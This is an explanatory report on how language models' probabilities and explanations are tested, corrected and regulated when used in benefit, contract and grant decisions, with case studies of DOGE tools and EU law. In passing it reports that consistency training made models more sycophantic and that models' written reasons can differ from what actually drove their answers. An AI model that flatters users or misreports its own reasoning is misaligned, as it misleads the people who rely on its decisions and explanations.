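None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. The shaded words made them agree with the AI more often, with no sign that the increase was limited to right answers. This is probably because most words in a fluent answer are predictable, so a false statement can appear with little or no shading, which readers may find reassuring. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it visual noise.

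The diagram reduced checking, with link clicks falling from 0.56 to 0.32 per question and web searches from 0.34 to 0.25. Twelve of the 48 people who saw the diagram reported checking nothing, compared with five in the group that saw a single percentage and four in the group that saw shaded words. Yet the diagram group agreed with the AI no more often than people who saw no uncertainty, and they were less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people examined the diagram instead of outside sources. Designs that explain decisions through arguments risk the same effect, because a clear layout of the model's reasons can feel like a check on those reasons.

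People who saw the diagram searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, and people who saw a single percentage also reported searching more when the AI was wrong. The group without a display showed no significant difference. The percentages may therefore have directed some of the checking toward the AI's wrong answers, but not enough to produce more right answers. The questions were also hard to settle by searching. One participant who described checking carefully and feeling very confident got half of them wrong, as many as expected from guessing.

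The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in appearance and in the measure of uncertainty they used. A bar with a percentage, an interactive diagram and red shading might affect people differently even if they carried the same information. Several of the effects were also only modestly significant, and with three displays and about a dozen outcomes, one or two such differences would be likely by chance. The researchers didn't correct the model's uncertainty estimates, because users of real systems see them uncorrected, and participants noticed that the estimates didn't always match the quality of the answers. The results therefore apply to displays of unreliable estimates, and a faithful signal might have worked better.

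### Whether a reviewer can catch an unmarked error

The group that saw no uncertainty gives a rough idea of what people catch unaided. They rejected 53% of the wrong answers but also 18% of the right ones. Suppose caseworkers treated the model's recommendations the same way, and the model was wrong about 10% of claims. After review, the share of wrong decisions would be

0.10 × 0.47 + 0.90 × 0.18 = 0.21

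so reviewing every claim would double the errors. With these rates, review reduces errors only if the model is wrong more than about 25% of the time.

The previous section assumed that a $60 review always reaches the right answer, which made it worth paying for whenever the risk of a $400 mistake was above 15%. If the reviewer were only as accurate as these participants, the risk would have to be above about 47%.

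A trained caseworker should do much better, because she knows the rules and can compare an hourly wage with the payslip in seconds. If only one recommendation in ten is wrong, she may reject fewer right ones than the participants did, but she may also become less alert to the wrong ones. The office can measure her alertness by adding test claims with known mistakes to her work and counting how many she corrects. Without such a test, it has little basis for assuming that a human reviewer makes the system safe, even where the law requires one.

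Judgements such as whether an employer's letter is credible are harder, because the caseworker may have no better evidence than the model. If the model's answer sounds certain, she has to find a reason for doubt herself. A long explanation may make her more confident without telling her anything new.

### When showing uncertainty helps

Showing uncertainty can help only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The office can check this on past claims before it shows caseworkers any hedges. If the model hedges 40% of its wrong recommendations and 35% of its right ones, the hedges will mostly waste caseworkers' time. Hedges are worth reading if they appear on 80% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones. In a batch of 1,000 claims with 100 mistakes, caseworkers would then examine 170 claims, including 80 of the 100 with mistakes.

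The other 20 mistakes would look like the 810 correct claims that the model stated without hedging. Better wording can't reveal them if the model is confident in them, so the office also needs to check a random sample of confident decisions. A thorough check of 100 of these 830 claims would find two or three mistakes on average. That is a poor way to correct individual decisions, but it could expose a pattern, such as the model misreading every payslip from one employer.

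The reader must also be able to act on the doubt. Yona and colleagues propose marking particular details, such as a date, instead of hedging a whole answer. With a note such as "the hourly wage is hard to read: $12, $14 or $15", the caseworker knows what to check and where. This is very different from shading thousands of words by token probability, so the result of the experiment with shaded words may not apply to such notes. The note would work best beside an image of the payslip, so that checking the source takes no more effort than reading the model's description of it.

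The office could have the caseworker enter the wage from the payslip before she sees the model's reading, so that the display doesn't replace the check. If the two differ, either she or the model has made a mistake. This adds time to every claim she reviews, so it makes sense mainly for the few facts that could change the result. None of these experiments tested this arrangement in a benefits office, and their participants had much less reason to care about a wrong answer than a claimant or caseworker would.

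## Trials of remedies

Displaying a probability better doesn't make it more accurate. The benefits office could instead correct the model's answers afterwards, train the model differently, buy a model built for decisions, make the decision with a formula that people can inspect, or refer doubtful claims to a caseworker. Trials have measured the effects of some of these remedies, but none used benefit claims.

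### Correcting the answers afterwards

The remedy that takes the least work is to ask the model several linked questions and then move its answers to the nearest coherent set. This is called projection, and "nearest" usually means the smallest sum of squared changes. Suppose the model is asked separately about three possible hourly wages and gives 50% to $12, 40% to $14 and 30% to $15. The total is 20 points too high, so projection subtracts a third of the excess from each answer, leaving about 43%, 33% and 23%.

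Projection doesn't use the evidence behind each answer, so it can rule out a wage to which the model gave some probability. If the three answers are 95%, 25% and 3%, subtracting an equal share of the excess from each would make the last one negative, so projection gives the nearest coherent set, which is 85%, 15% and 0%. Dividing each answer by the total gives about 77%, 20% and 2%, which is also coherent and rules nothing out. The laws of probability give no reason to prefer either correction.

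*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* compares projection with several alternatives. GPT-5.1 searched the news and forecast the answers to 1,587 questions from a public benchmark. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its opposite, a set of mutually exclusive alternatives, and a chain of narrower and broader versions. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, to read a group of related questions with GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning, and to give new probabilities. Its training rewarded accuracy on past events, agreement between related answers, and closeness to the original forecasts. The table shows how each method changed the Brier score (lower is better) and the size of the contradictions between forecasts for a question and those for its opposite or alternatives.

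| Method | Brier score | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs of GPT-5.1 | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Trained model with no reward for agreement | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model with ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |

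Projection removed every contradiction but made the forecasts only slightly more accurate. The trained model improved accuracy more because its input included the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, it did no better than projection.

The last two rows weaken the idea that reconciling related forecasts makes them more accurate. The trained model was about as accurate when it was not given the related questions, and when its training didn't reward agreement. The small differences from the full version could be due to chance, as could the difference in accuracy between the full version and the average of ten runs. The accuracy probably came from the extra reasoning and from training on past events, while the reward for agreement removed most of the remaining contradictions.

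Dragonevskiy tried projection on a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which judged true-or-false statements correctly about half the time. On pairs of a statement and its negation, projection raised accuracy from 53% to 61%. This makes sense because a model that gives both statements a probability above 50% must be wrong about one of them, and projection forces a choice. On pairs that asked about the same statement in two ways, accuracy fell from 50% to 47%, a change small enough that it could be chance. Projection averages the model's two guesses on these pairs, which adds no knowledge.

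Projection also can't correct an error that all the answers share, such as monthly pay that the model reads as weekly pay every time.

Projection can destroy useful information. Suppose the model gives one claimant 50% for "eligible" and 50% for "ineligible", and gives another 90% for both. Projection turns both pairs into 50% and 50%, which hides the contradiction in the model's answers about the second claimant. Since large contradictions tend to go with inaccurate answers, the office should record how much projection changes the answers and refer claims where the change is large.

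Someone also has to specify the links between questions correctly. In the forecasting experiment, a checking model rejected 35 of the 404 sets of alternatives that Claude had written. If the office listed "approved" and "refused" as the only possible results in its software, forgetting that a claimant can withdraw, projection would wrongly force the two probabilities to add up to 100%.

### Training a model to be coherent

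Andrews proposes to penalise contradictions during training. The arbitrage profit is a suitable penalty because a computer can calculate it without the right answers and it changes smoothly as the probabilities change. A second model could search for the questions that expose the largest contradictions. Andrews reports no training results and presents the penalty as a supplement to other training.

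Dragonevskiy has tried this kind of training on small open models. The full version minimised

L = L_task + λ × (guaranteed profit) + μ × (p − t)²

where L_task measures errors on factual yes-or-no questions, p is the model's probability for a statement, and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The weights λ and μ set how much the other two terms matter. The last term is needed because a model can avoid all guaranteed losses by answering 50% to everything. With μ at 0.5, answering 50% to a true statement costs 0.125, while answering 95% costs about 0.001.

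The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first column of figures is the typical gap between 100% and the sum of the probabilities for a statement and its negation. The second is the average difference between the model's answers to the same question in two formats.

| Training | Gap for negations | Difference between formats | Right on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 points | 19 points | 55% |
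| Facts only | 56 points | 23 points | 83% |
| Facts and profit penalty | 0.6 points | 9 points | 79% |
| Facts, profit penalty and accuracy term | 0.3 points | 8 points | 85% |

The third row comes from an earlier experiment with four training runs, in which training on facts alone reached 86%. Two of the four runs with the profit penalty became coherent by giving answers that no longer tracked the facts, and their accuracy on questions that chained several comparisons fell to chance. Some failed models assigned 50% to everything, while others gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts. The accuracy term mostly prevented these failures.

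Another experiment kept the accuracy term but removed the profit penalty. The gap for negations was then 24 points, so the accuracy term had produced part of that improvement. The difference between formats was 27 points, no better than after training on facts alone, so the improvement there came from the profit penalty.

These are one author's results, mostly on questions built from the same templates as the training questions. The method also needed new settings for a larger model. With the smaller model's settings, one of four runs with a 7-billion-parameter model was right only 51% of the time on new facts. Finding settings that work for a large commercial model might take a long search.

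Training on right answers sometimes also reduces contradictions. Andrews describes work by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning to reward models for accurate forecasts of real events. Their models then contradicted themselves less on the consistency test by Paleka and colleagues, although the training hadn't targeted consistency. Contradictions also roughly halved in the forecasting model in the first table when its training didn't reward agreement. Yet training on facts alone made Dragonevskiy's model contradict itself more. This may be because his training pushed the model towards a definite yes or no, whereas the forecasting model's training rewarded accurate probabilities. No one has tested this explanation directly.

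Andrews also describes a study by Qiu and colleagues (2026), which found that language models apply Bayes' rule badly but do much better, including on new tasks, after training on a Bayesian model's answers. An office that had a good Bayesian model of benefit claims could use it directly, so this training would be most useful for evidence that such a model can't process, such as letters.

Potash summarises a more ambitious design from LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit. Its "Predictor" would estimate the probability of a statement either directly or by averaging over possible explanations that another component suggests. Training penalises inconsistent probabilities for those explanations. In theory, only the correct Bayesian probabilities minimise the penalty, and with them both methods give the same answer.

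That guarantee assumes perfect training, which real training can only approximate. Potash's experiment used seven ordinary models, so it doesn't test the design. It does provide a baseline for judging the design, because the direct and step-by-step answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 already agreed to within two percentage points on average.

Consistency training can also lead a model to the wrong answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models on the relations between their answers, but they cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, or inclined to agree with the user. A consistency penalty only requires two answers to match, whether or not they are right. Suppose the office's model gives a claimant a 60% chance of being eligible when it sees only her payslips, and 30% when it also sees a caseworker's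 note that she is "probably over the limit". Training could close the gap by teaching the model to ignore such notes or to lower its estimates for every claimant.

### A model built to return probabilities

Jev, the specialised model in the negation test described earlier, comes from TypeSafe, a San Francisco company that announced it in September 2026. According to AI Engineer's conference profile *Jev CEO* (2026), software sends Jev a case and a question with a fixed type of answer. Jev can choose among listed options, give a score, or estimate the probability that a statement is true. TypeSafe calls its training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions" but hasn't published Jev's architecture, so outsiders have to judge it by its answers.

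Li and colleagues tested it on 160 items. In 100, the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the other 60, it was to decide whether passages from a medical study supported a "yes", a "no" or neither. For each item, the researchers asked separately whether each of the three labels applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked one multiple-choice question. Because exactly one label is correct, the ten answers constrain each other, so contradictions can be found without knowing the correct label.

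The probabilities a model gives a statement and its negation should sum to 1. Across 480 such pairs, Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, while Qwen3.8-27B's were off by 0.293 with token probabilities and 0.122 with written probabilities.

A model can do well on this test just by being confident, since answers near 0 and 1 leave less room for error. Li and colleagues therefore compared Jev with Qwen's token probabilities on the 253 pairs where both gave the statement a similar probability. The average error was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen. Removing double negatives such as "the label is not contradiction" widened the difference, so they didn't explain it either. Jev's answers vary slightly when someone repeats a question, but this would produce an error of only about 0.013.

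Jev did worse with three options. When Li and colleagues asked about each label separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Jev gave each label an average probability of 0.38, but the probabilities of three exclusive labels should average 0.33. This excess is included three times in a test with three labels, compared with once in a test with one statement and its negation.

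The probabilities from the multiple-choice questions always added up to 1, but they differed from those from the yes-or-no questions by 9 points on average. If the benefits office wants to know which of three wages is on a payslip, it should therefore ask one multiple-choice question. It should also choose its cut-off using the same form of question it will use on real claims. A 40% cut-off that works for multiple-choice answers may approve too many people if the office applies it to separate yes-or-no answers.

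The comparison doesn't show that Jev is more coherent than the best general models. Li and colleagues tested only one other model, a mid-sized one with its reasoning mode switched off. In Potash's experiment, which used different questions, the probabilities that each of the seven recent models gave to a complete set of alternatives typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%. Jev's main advantage may therefore be that it is quick and cheap. The 3,360 calls in the test cost less than eight cents in total.

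Coherence is also weak evidence of accuracy. Jev's most probable label matched the reference label for 64% of the items, compared with 56% for Qwen. AI Engineer notes that buyers still need to test Jev's accuracy on their own tasks. Another drawback for a benefits office is that Jev returns a probability without a written reason, so a refused claimant would learn what the model concluded but not which fact to challenge.

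### Moving the decision into arguments

Alternatively, a language model can gather the arguments and a fixed formula can weigh them. Freedman and Toni used this design, called an argumentative LLM, in their coherence test. The claim and each argument get a base score between 0 and 1, and the formula works from the outermost arguments inwards to calculate the claim's strength.

In one common formula, called DF-QuAD, a statement with base score b, total support S and total attack A has the strength

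b − b(A − S) if A ≥ S

b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S > A

If two arguments with strengths s₁ and s₂ are on the same side, their total is 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂).

Suppose the claim is that a claimant's income will stay under the limit, with a base score of 0.5. The model writes a supporting argument that her extra shifts end in March, according to her employer's letter (0.8). It writes an attacking argument that her last three payslips, continued for a year, would put her over the limit (0.7). It also writes an argument against the first one, which is that the letter is unsigned (0.5).

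The attack on the letter reduces its strength to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The claim then has support of 0.4 and attack of 0.7, so its strength is

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.35

With a cut-off of 0.40, the office refuses her. The refusal letter can show the whole calculation, so she knows how to respond. If she sends a signed copy of the supporting letter, the attack on that letter disappears and its strength returns to 0.8. The claim's strength becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.55, and the office has to approve her. When a language model makes the decision itself, she has no assurance that answering the stated objection will change the result.

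The formula is exact, but the scores it uses are a language model's guesses. If the model had given "the letter is unsigned" a score of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the letter's strength would have been 0.56 and the claim's 0.43, enough for approval. Few people could explain why the score should be 0.5 rather than 0.3.

The choice of arguments matters as much as the scores. Suppose the model's output includes the argument from the letter twice in different words, and the missing signature weakens both versions to 0.4. The formula counts them as separate arguments, with a total of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. This repetition raises the claim's strength to 0.47, which is enough for the office to approve her.

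The formula reduces the effect of some errors. In this example, an error of 0.1 in the score for the payslips changes the result by only 0.05. But the formula can't remove an error that affects many scores, such as a tendency to overrate official documents. It also doesn't prevent contradictory answers, because the model may write different arguments when asked whether the claimant is ineligible. This may explain why combining written arguments by formula barely improved coherence in Freedman and Toni's experiment.

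The resulting argument strength is also not a probability. The office set its 40% cut-off from the costs of wrong approvals and refusals, so the cut-off suits argument strengths only if about 40% of claimants with a strength of 0.40 are eligible. The office would have to check this on past claims and probably choose a different cut-off.

An exact rule therefore makes a decision easier to challenge without making it more likely to be right. It helps most when people can settle disputes about the inputs. Anyone can see whether a letter has a signature, and the office could publish a fixed score for unsigned letters so that a successful challenge changes the rule for everyone. It helps less when the dispute is over an employer's credibility. The model may have lowered the score because of last year's refusal, and the graph of arguments wouldn't show that.

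### Moving the decision into an equation

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, use a language model to build an equation that then makes the decisions. For loan applications, the model first names yes-or-no factors, such as whether the applicant has stable employment. It then judges up to 256 imaginary applicants with different combinations of factors, using seven phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". An algorithm alternates between estimating what probability each phrase stands for and fitting the equation

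P(approve) = σ(α + Σ_j β_j f_j + Σ_{i<j} γ_ij f_i f_j)

where f_j is 1 if factor j is favourable and 0 otherwise, β_j is its weight, γ_ij is the extra effect of two favourable factors together, and α is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a probability. In the loan example, a good credit history had a weight of 1.43. Leaving aside its interactions with other factors, this multiplies the odds of approval by about 4.2, which would lift an applicant from 40% to 74%.

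When a real application arrives, the language model classifies each factor as favourable, unfavourable or unknown. If any are unknown, it generates 50 plausible completions of the file, and the system averages the equation's results over them.

Because IDEA's equation determines the choice, its weights are the real reasons for the result, given the factors. A reviewer can also edit the weights. In a test on everyday reasoning tasks, telling Qwen3-32B to ignore a factor reduced that factor's influence by 6% to 41%, depending on the prompting method, while deleting the factor from the equation reduced it by 100%.

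The experiment guaranteed that perfect score by changing the deleted factor and holding the others fixed. In a real case, the language model reads all the factors from the same file. If the office deletes "claimed benefits before" from the equation, the model may still see the earlier claims and judge the applicant's employment less stable because of them. To exclude a fact properly, the office has to remove it from the file as well.

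An office could easily miss that deleting the positive weight on credit history also means scoring everyone as if their history were bad, unless it raises the constant or fits the equation again. A favourable factor counts as 1 and an unfavourable one as 0, so the deletion removes the points for a good history without adding any for a bad one.

He and colleagues report that IDEA with Qwen3-32B averaged 78.6% accuracy across five datasets, compared with 77.9% for GPT-5.2. IDEA's accuracy was 68.9% on German credit applications, the dataset closest to a benefits decision. In that dataset, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so approving everyone would be 70% accurate.

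They also describe the probabilities as calibrated, but their test was to judge which of two sets of facts supported a conclusion more strongly. This measures whether the probabilities are in the right order. It doesn't show that conclusions given a probability of 70% turn out true 70% of the time.

Reading the file may be the weakest step. Human annotators found that Qwen3-32B classified factors correctly 86% of the time. If that rate applied to the seven factors in the loan example and mistakes were independent, the model would read all seven correctly for about 36% of applicants. The list of factors can also be incomplete. The model had found six of the nine factors that three credit analysts named. It missed the applicant's existing relationship with the bank, the regional economy and the quality of any guarantor.

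People can at least see these errors. An applicant who sees that the bank recorded her employment as unstable can send in her contract, and an analyst can add a missing factor for everyone. In 100 cases that IDEA had got wrong, experts corrected 38% by editing the equation, compared with 12% when they gave equivalent feedback to a language model in words. But the experiment covered only cases already known to be wrong. An edit that fixes one claim may make a correct result on another claim wrong, so the office should test every edit on a large set of past claims before using it.

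### Referring claims the model can't settle

None of these remedies makes the model right about every claim, so the office still has to decide which claims to send to a caseworker. It can use the prediction sets described earlier and refer any claim whose set contains both "eligible" and "ineligible".

Conformal prediction builds such sets from past claims, even if the model is badly calibrated. Suppose the office has 99 past claims with known outcomes. For each one, it records the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, then sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The 90th is 62%. If the next claim comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that its error is 62% or less, and hence that the model gives the true outcome a probability of at least 38%.

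The office can now include in the set every outcome with an estimated probability of at least 38%. A claimant with a 70% estimated probability of being eligible gets only "eligible", one with 20% gets only "ineligible", and one with 50% gets both. In the long run, at least 90% of the sets will contain the true outcome.

The method keeps its 90% guarantee even when a poor model makes confident mistakes, but the model then decides very few claims. If the model had given the true outcome a probability below 5% in 15 of the 99 past claims, the 90th error would be above 95%. The office would then have to refer everyone whose predicted probability was between 5% and 95%.

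The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it covers all claims, not just those the software decides. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sets contain both possible outcomes, and therefore the true one. If 900 of the 1,000 sets contain the truth, only 500 of the other 600 do, so the software gets 100 of its 600 decisions wrong, an error rate of 17%. The office could still truthfully advertise 90% coverage.

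An office that automates decisions should measure their error rate directly. It can choose a confidence cut-off, let the software decide only claims above it, and check those decisions on past claims. Even if the software makes no mistakes, the office must check 59 decisions before it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. It must also choose the cut-off before looking at these claims. If it tries 20 cut-offs and keeps the one with the fewest errors, its low error count will be partly luck.

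Like calibration, both methods can meet their target overall and still fail for people on zero-hours contracts. The office can fix this by using each group's past claims separately, but small groups often have too few. With fewer than nine past claims, conformal prediction at the 90% level must include both outcomes in every set.

The guarantees no longer hold when new claims differ from the old ones, such as after the legislature changes the income limit or a large local employer changes its shifts. They also fail if the office updates the model, and can fail if a developer merely rewords the prompt, because the same model can then give very different probabilities for the same claims.

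The office may also never learn whether its refusals were correct. It can check an approved claimant's income at the end of the year, but it has no reason to check on someone it refused. If it builds its sets only from approved claims, the past cases will include few people whom the model wrongly classified as ineligible, and the guarantee won't cover the people most likely to need it. To avoid this, the office would have to follow up a random sample of refused claimants and find out how many had qualified.

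## Deployed systems and what the law requires of them

Most of the remedies in the previous section need recorded probabilities to compare with outcomes. In two well-documented cases from 2025, US officials used language models to help choose which contracts and grants to cancel, and the models returned a label and a short explanation instead of a probability. Both cases involved the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk.

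### Contracts for veterans' services

A presidential order of February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the armed forces, had 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on March 17 and wrote a tool to screen the contracts the next day. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the code and the contracts the tool had flagged. It showed them to half a dozen experts on AI and government procurement, who all called the code flawed.

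The tool used older OpenAI models in two steps. The model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then classified the contract as "munchable" or not and wrote a justification. "Munchable" was Lavingia's word for a contract that the VA could cancel. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. The prompt included an instruction to spare contracts for direct patient care but did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits". ProPublica does not mention a probability or confidence score in its accounts of the tool.

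The first step produced some obvious errors. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. At that price they would have cost about $37 billion in total, and the repeated figure alone should have prompted a check. ProPublica's analysis of the prompts traces the wrong values to outdated versions of contracts and to unrelated numbers on the same page. A public database already held the correct values, so this step didn't need a language model. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the errors.

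The second step could treat missing information as grounds for a decision. For one contract, the model marked every field "not found" but still labelled the contract munchable. It cited a lack of evidence of essential medical work, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients safely. Anyone who read the justification could see that the model had made an assumption, but the label looked the same as any other. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it refused every claimant whose payslip was unreadable instead of asking for a clearer copy.

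Nearly every justification mentioned "direct patient care". The stated reason for flagging internet services was that they were several layers removed from such care. The model also flagged a contract for checking medical records and billing, though its justification described the work as essential. These justifications closely follow the wording of the prompt, but that doesn't prove the wording caused the labels, since a model's stated reasons can differ from the real ones. DOGE could have tested this by removing the phrase from the prompt and rerunning the same contracts.

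ProPublica also found that the only clarifications about past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, which suggests that DOGE did not correct it for flagging contracts wrongly. Lavingia said one set of instructions probably dated from a session in which a colleague complained that the tool wasn't aggressive enough. Such edits lower the cut-off for cancelling a contract without requiring anyone to say how much harm a wrongful cancellation would do. If the model had returned probabilities, DOGE would have had to lower a numerical cut-off that others could see and dispute.

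The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One paid to maintain a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. It isn't clear that the tool caused any of these cancellations. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts overall. If it had picked 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, the tool would have flagged about 16 of them, which is not far below two dozen. The real overlap may be much larger, because the VA's published lists were incomplete. ProPublica later reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee had identified 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the VA had disclosed.

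Lavingia said the VA cancelled no contracts without human review, and the VA described several rounds of review by its own experts. But many people at the VA told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited them to 255 characters. If the same limits applied to the contracts his tool flagged, reviewers had little chance to correct the tool's mistakes.

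These problems became public because a source gave ProPublica the code and the flagged contracts. One of the reporters told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that having the results let the team see where the tool had made mistakes. Lavingia had also posted a version of the code online, with Musk's approval. Some contractors then wrote to him asking why they had lost contracts or how to avoid losing them. They could read the tool's criteria in the code, but not the model's output for their own contracts.

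### Grants for the humanities

The National Endowment for the Humanities, a US agency that funds museums and scholars, cancelled many grants in April 2025. DOGE had used ChatGPT to look for links between grants and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Fortune (2026) reports that each prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer "Yes." or "No." followed by an explanation, all in under 120 characters.

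One of the cancelled grants was for the High Point Museum, a history museum in North Carolina that had requested $349,000 to replace its heating and cooling system. ChatGPT answered "Yes", and its explanation began with how better heating and cooling would help preserve the collections.

Like the handoffs described earlier, this format hid the difference between a near-tie and a confident answer, since both would start with "Yes." The model also had to answer before explaining, so the written explanation can't have helped it reach the answer.

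Attaching a probability to each answer would not have fixed the question. Most museum projects have some remote connection to public access, so "Yes" may often be a defensible answer to whether they relate "at all" to DEI. A model could be perfectly calibrated on that question and still be useless for deciding which grants to cancel. The benefits office would have the same problem if it asked whether anything in a claimant's file related to income above the limit.

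The prompts and answers became public through a lawsuit over the cancellations, which Judge Colleen McMahon found unconstitutional. According to PBS, the government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification of grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". The benefits office could expect a similar response if it blamed its model for a refusal. But McMahon objected to the classification itself, so more accurate or better calibrated answers would not have made the cancellations constitutional.

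### How little is on record

Two cases can't show how often LLM components fail, especially since these became known through a leak and a lawsuit, which are more likely when something has gone wrong. Both cases also concern organisations that receive government money, rather than individuals. Comparable records are hard to find for credit, insurance and hiring, where companies usually keep their prompts and model outputs private.

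The VA has considered using AI for decisions much closer to those of the benefits office. In a March 2025 email that ProPublica obtained, a senior VA official wrote that the agency receives over 2 million disability claims a year and takes 130 days on average to decide one. A small pilot had cut the time to under 30 days for 3% of recent claims, and the official wanted to extend this to 30% of claims, then to more. The email refers to "AI and other automation", so it doesn't establish that a language model was involved.

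### The European right to an explanation

European law lets people demand some of the information that emerged by accident in the US cases. The leading judgment, C-203/22, concerns an automated credit assessment and does not mention a language model. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports that an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency, had assessed her credit standing as insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that her credit score was actually good.

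The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide this information. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

The Court answered in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court suggested that the company might tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service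 providers about the judgment.

The Court's point about algorithms applies even more strongly to language models. A claimant given the billions of parameters in the benefits office's model would learn nothing about why she was refused. The prompt would be more useful, but it shows only what the office told the model to do. For example, the VA's prompt included an instruction to spare direct patient care, but nobody could have predicted from it that the model would reject ceiling lift maintenance.

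The office might instead send the claimant the reasons that the model wrote, but these may not be enough. In the passage that datenschutz notizen quotes, the Court requires an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. Models often leave out what drove their answers, so a model's written reasons are not by themselves evidence of the principles it applied. The Court did not discuss this question, so it is uncertain how it would treat such reasons.

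The office can explain much of a decision without relying on the model's account of itself. It can take from its records the hours and pay that the model extracted, the probability and the cut-off. It can also run the claim again with different data to find out what would have changed the result. Suppose the model gives the claimant a 19% chance with 30 hours of work a week, and between 86% and 90% in ten runs with 20 hours. Based on these measurements, the office can tell her that it would have approved her claim at 20 hours.

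The hardest part to explain is a judgement, such as why the model treated an employer's letter as unreliable. The office can test whether a signature or a date changes the result, but it can't test everything that might have influenced the model. If the office can't identify the principles the model applied, a strict reading of the ruling would be a reason not to let the model make that judgement alone.

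The right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, but an office may not be able to avoid it by adding a caseworker who approves whatever the model recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a probability of repayment can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Companies can't refuse to explain a decision just because the method is a trade secret. They have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. But an office that rents a commercial model may have little to hand over, because only the supplier can examine the model's internal activity.

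### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that generally count as high-risk, including decisions about public benefits, creditworthiness and job applications. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, from its deployer, which here is the benefits office.

| Article | Who benefits directly | Main requirement | Starting date for uses in Annex III |
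|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The deployer | Instructions that cover accuracy and how to interpret the output | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Staff who oversee the system | A system that they can understand and monitor | 2 December 2027 |
| 15 | Everyone affected | Appropriate accuracy and resistance to errors and attacks | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The person affected by a decision | An explanation from the deployer | 2 August 2026, with the doubts described below |

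The European Commission's *Article 13*, the current text on transparency, requires the provider to tell the deployer how accurate the system is, by which metrics, and what might reduce its accuracy. "When appropriate", the provider must also report how the system performs for particular groups, which could reveal a problem with zero-hours contracts. None of this information has to reach the claimant.

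In the European Commission's published text, Article 14 on human oversight requires the provider to enable the people overseeing a system to notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Awareness is a modest standard, because caseworkers who know about this risk may still accept wrong answers, as many people did in the experiment with medical questions.

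The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the provider to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions. The system must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

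The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the claimant herself the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision only has to be based on the system's output, so the right can apply even if a caseworker made the final decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

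BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. That would be a sensible standard, but the article itself doesn't mention challenges. An office might claim to comply by writing that "an AI system assessed your income, and the assessment was the main reason for refusal", which gives the claimant nothing specific to dispute.

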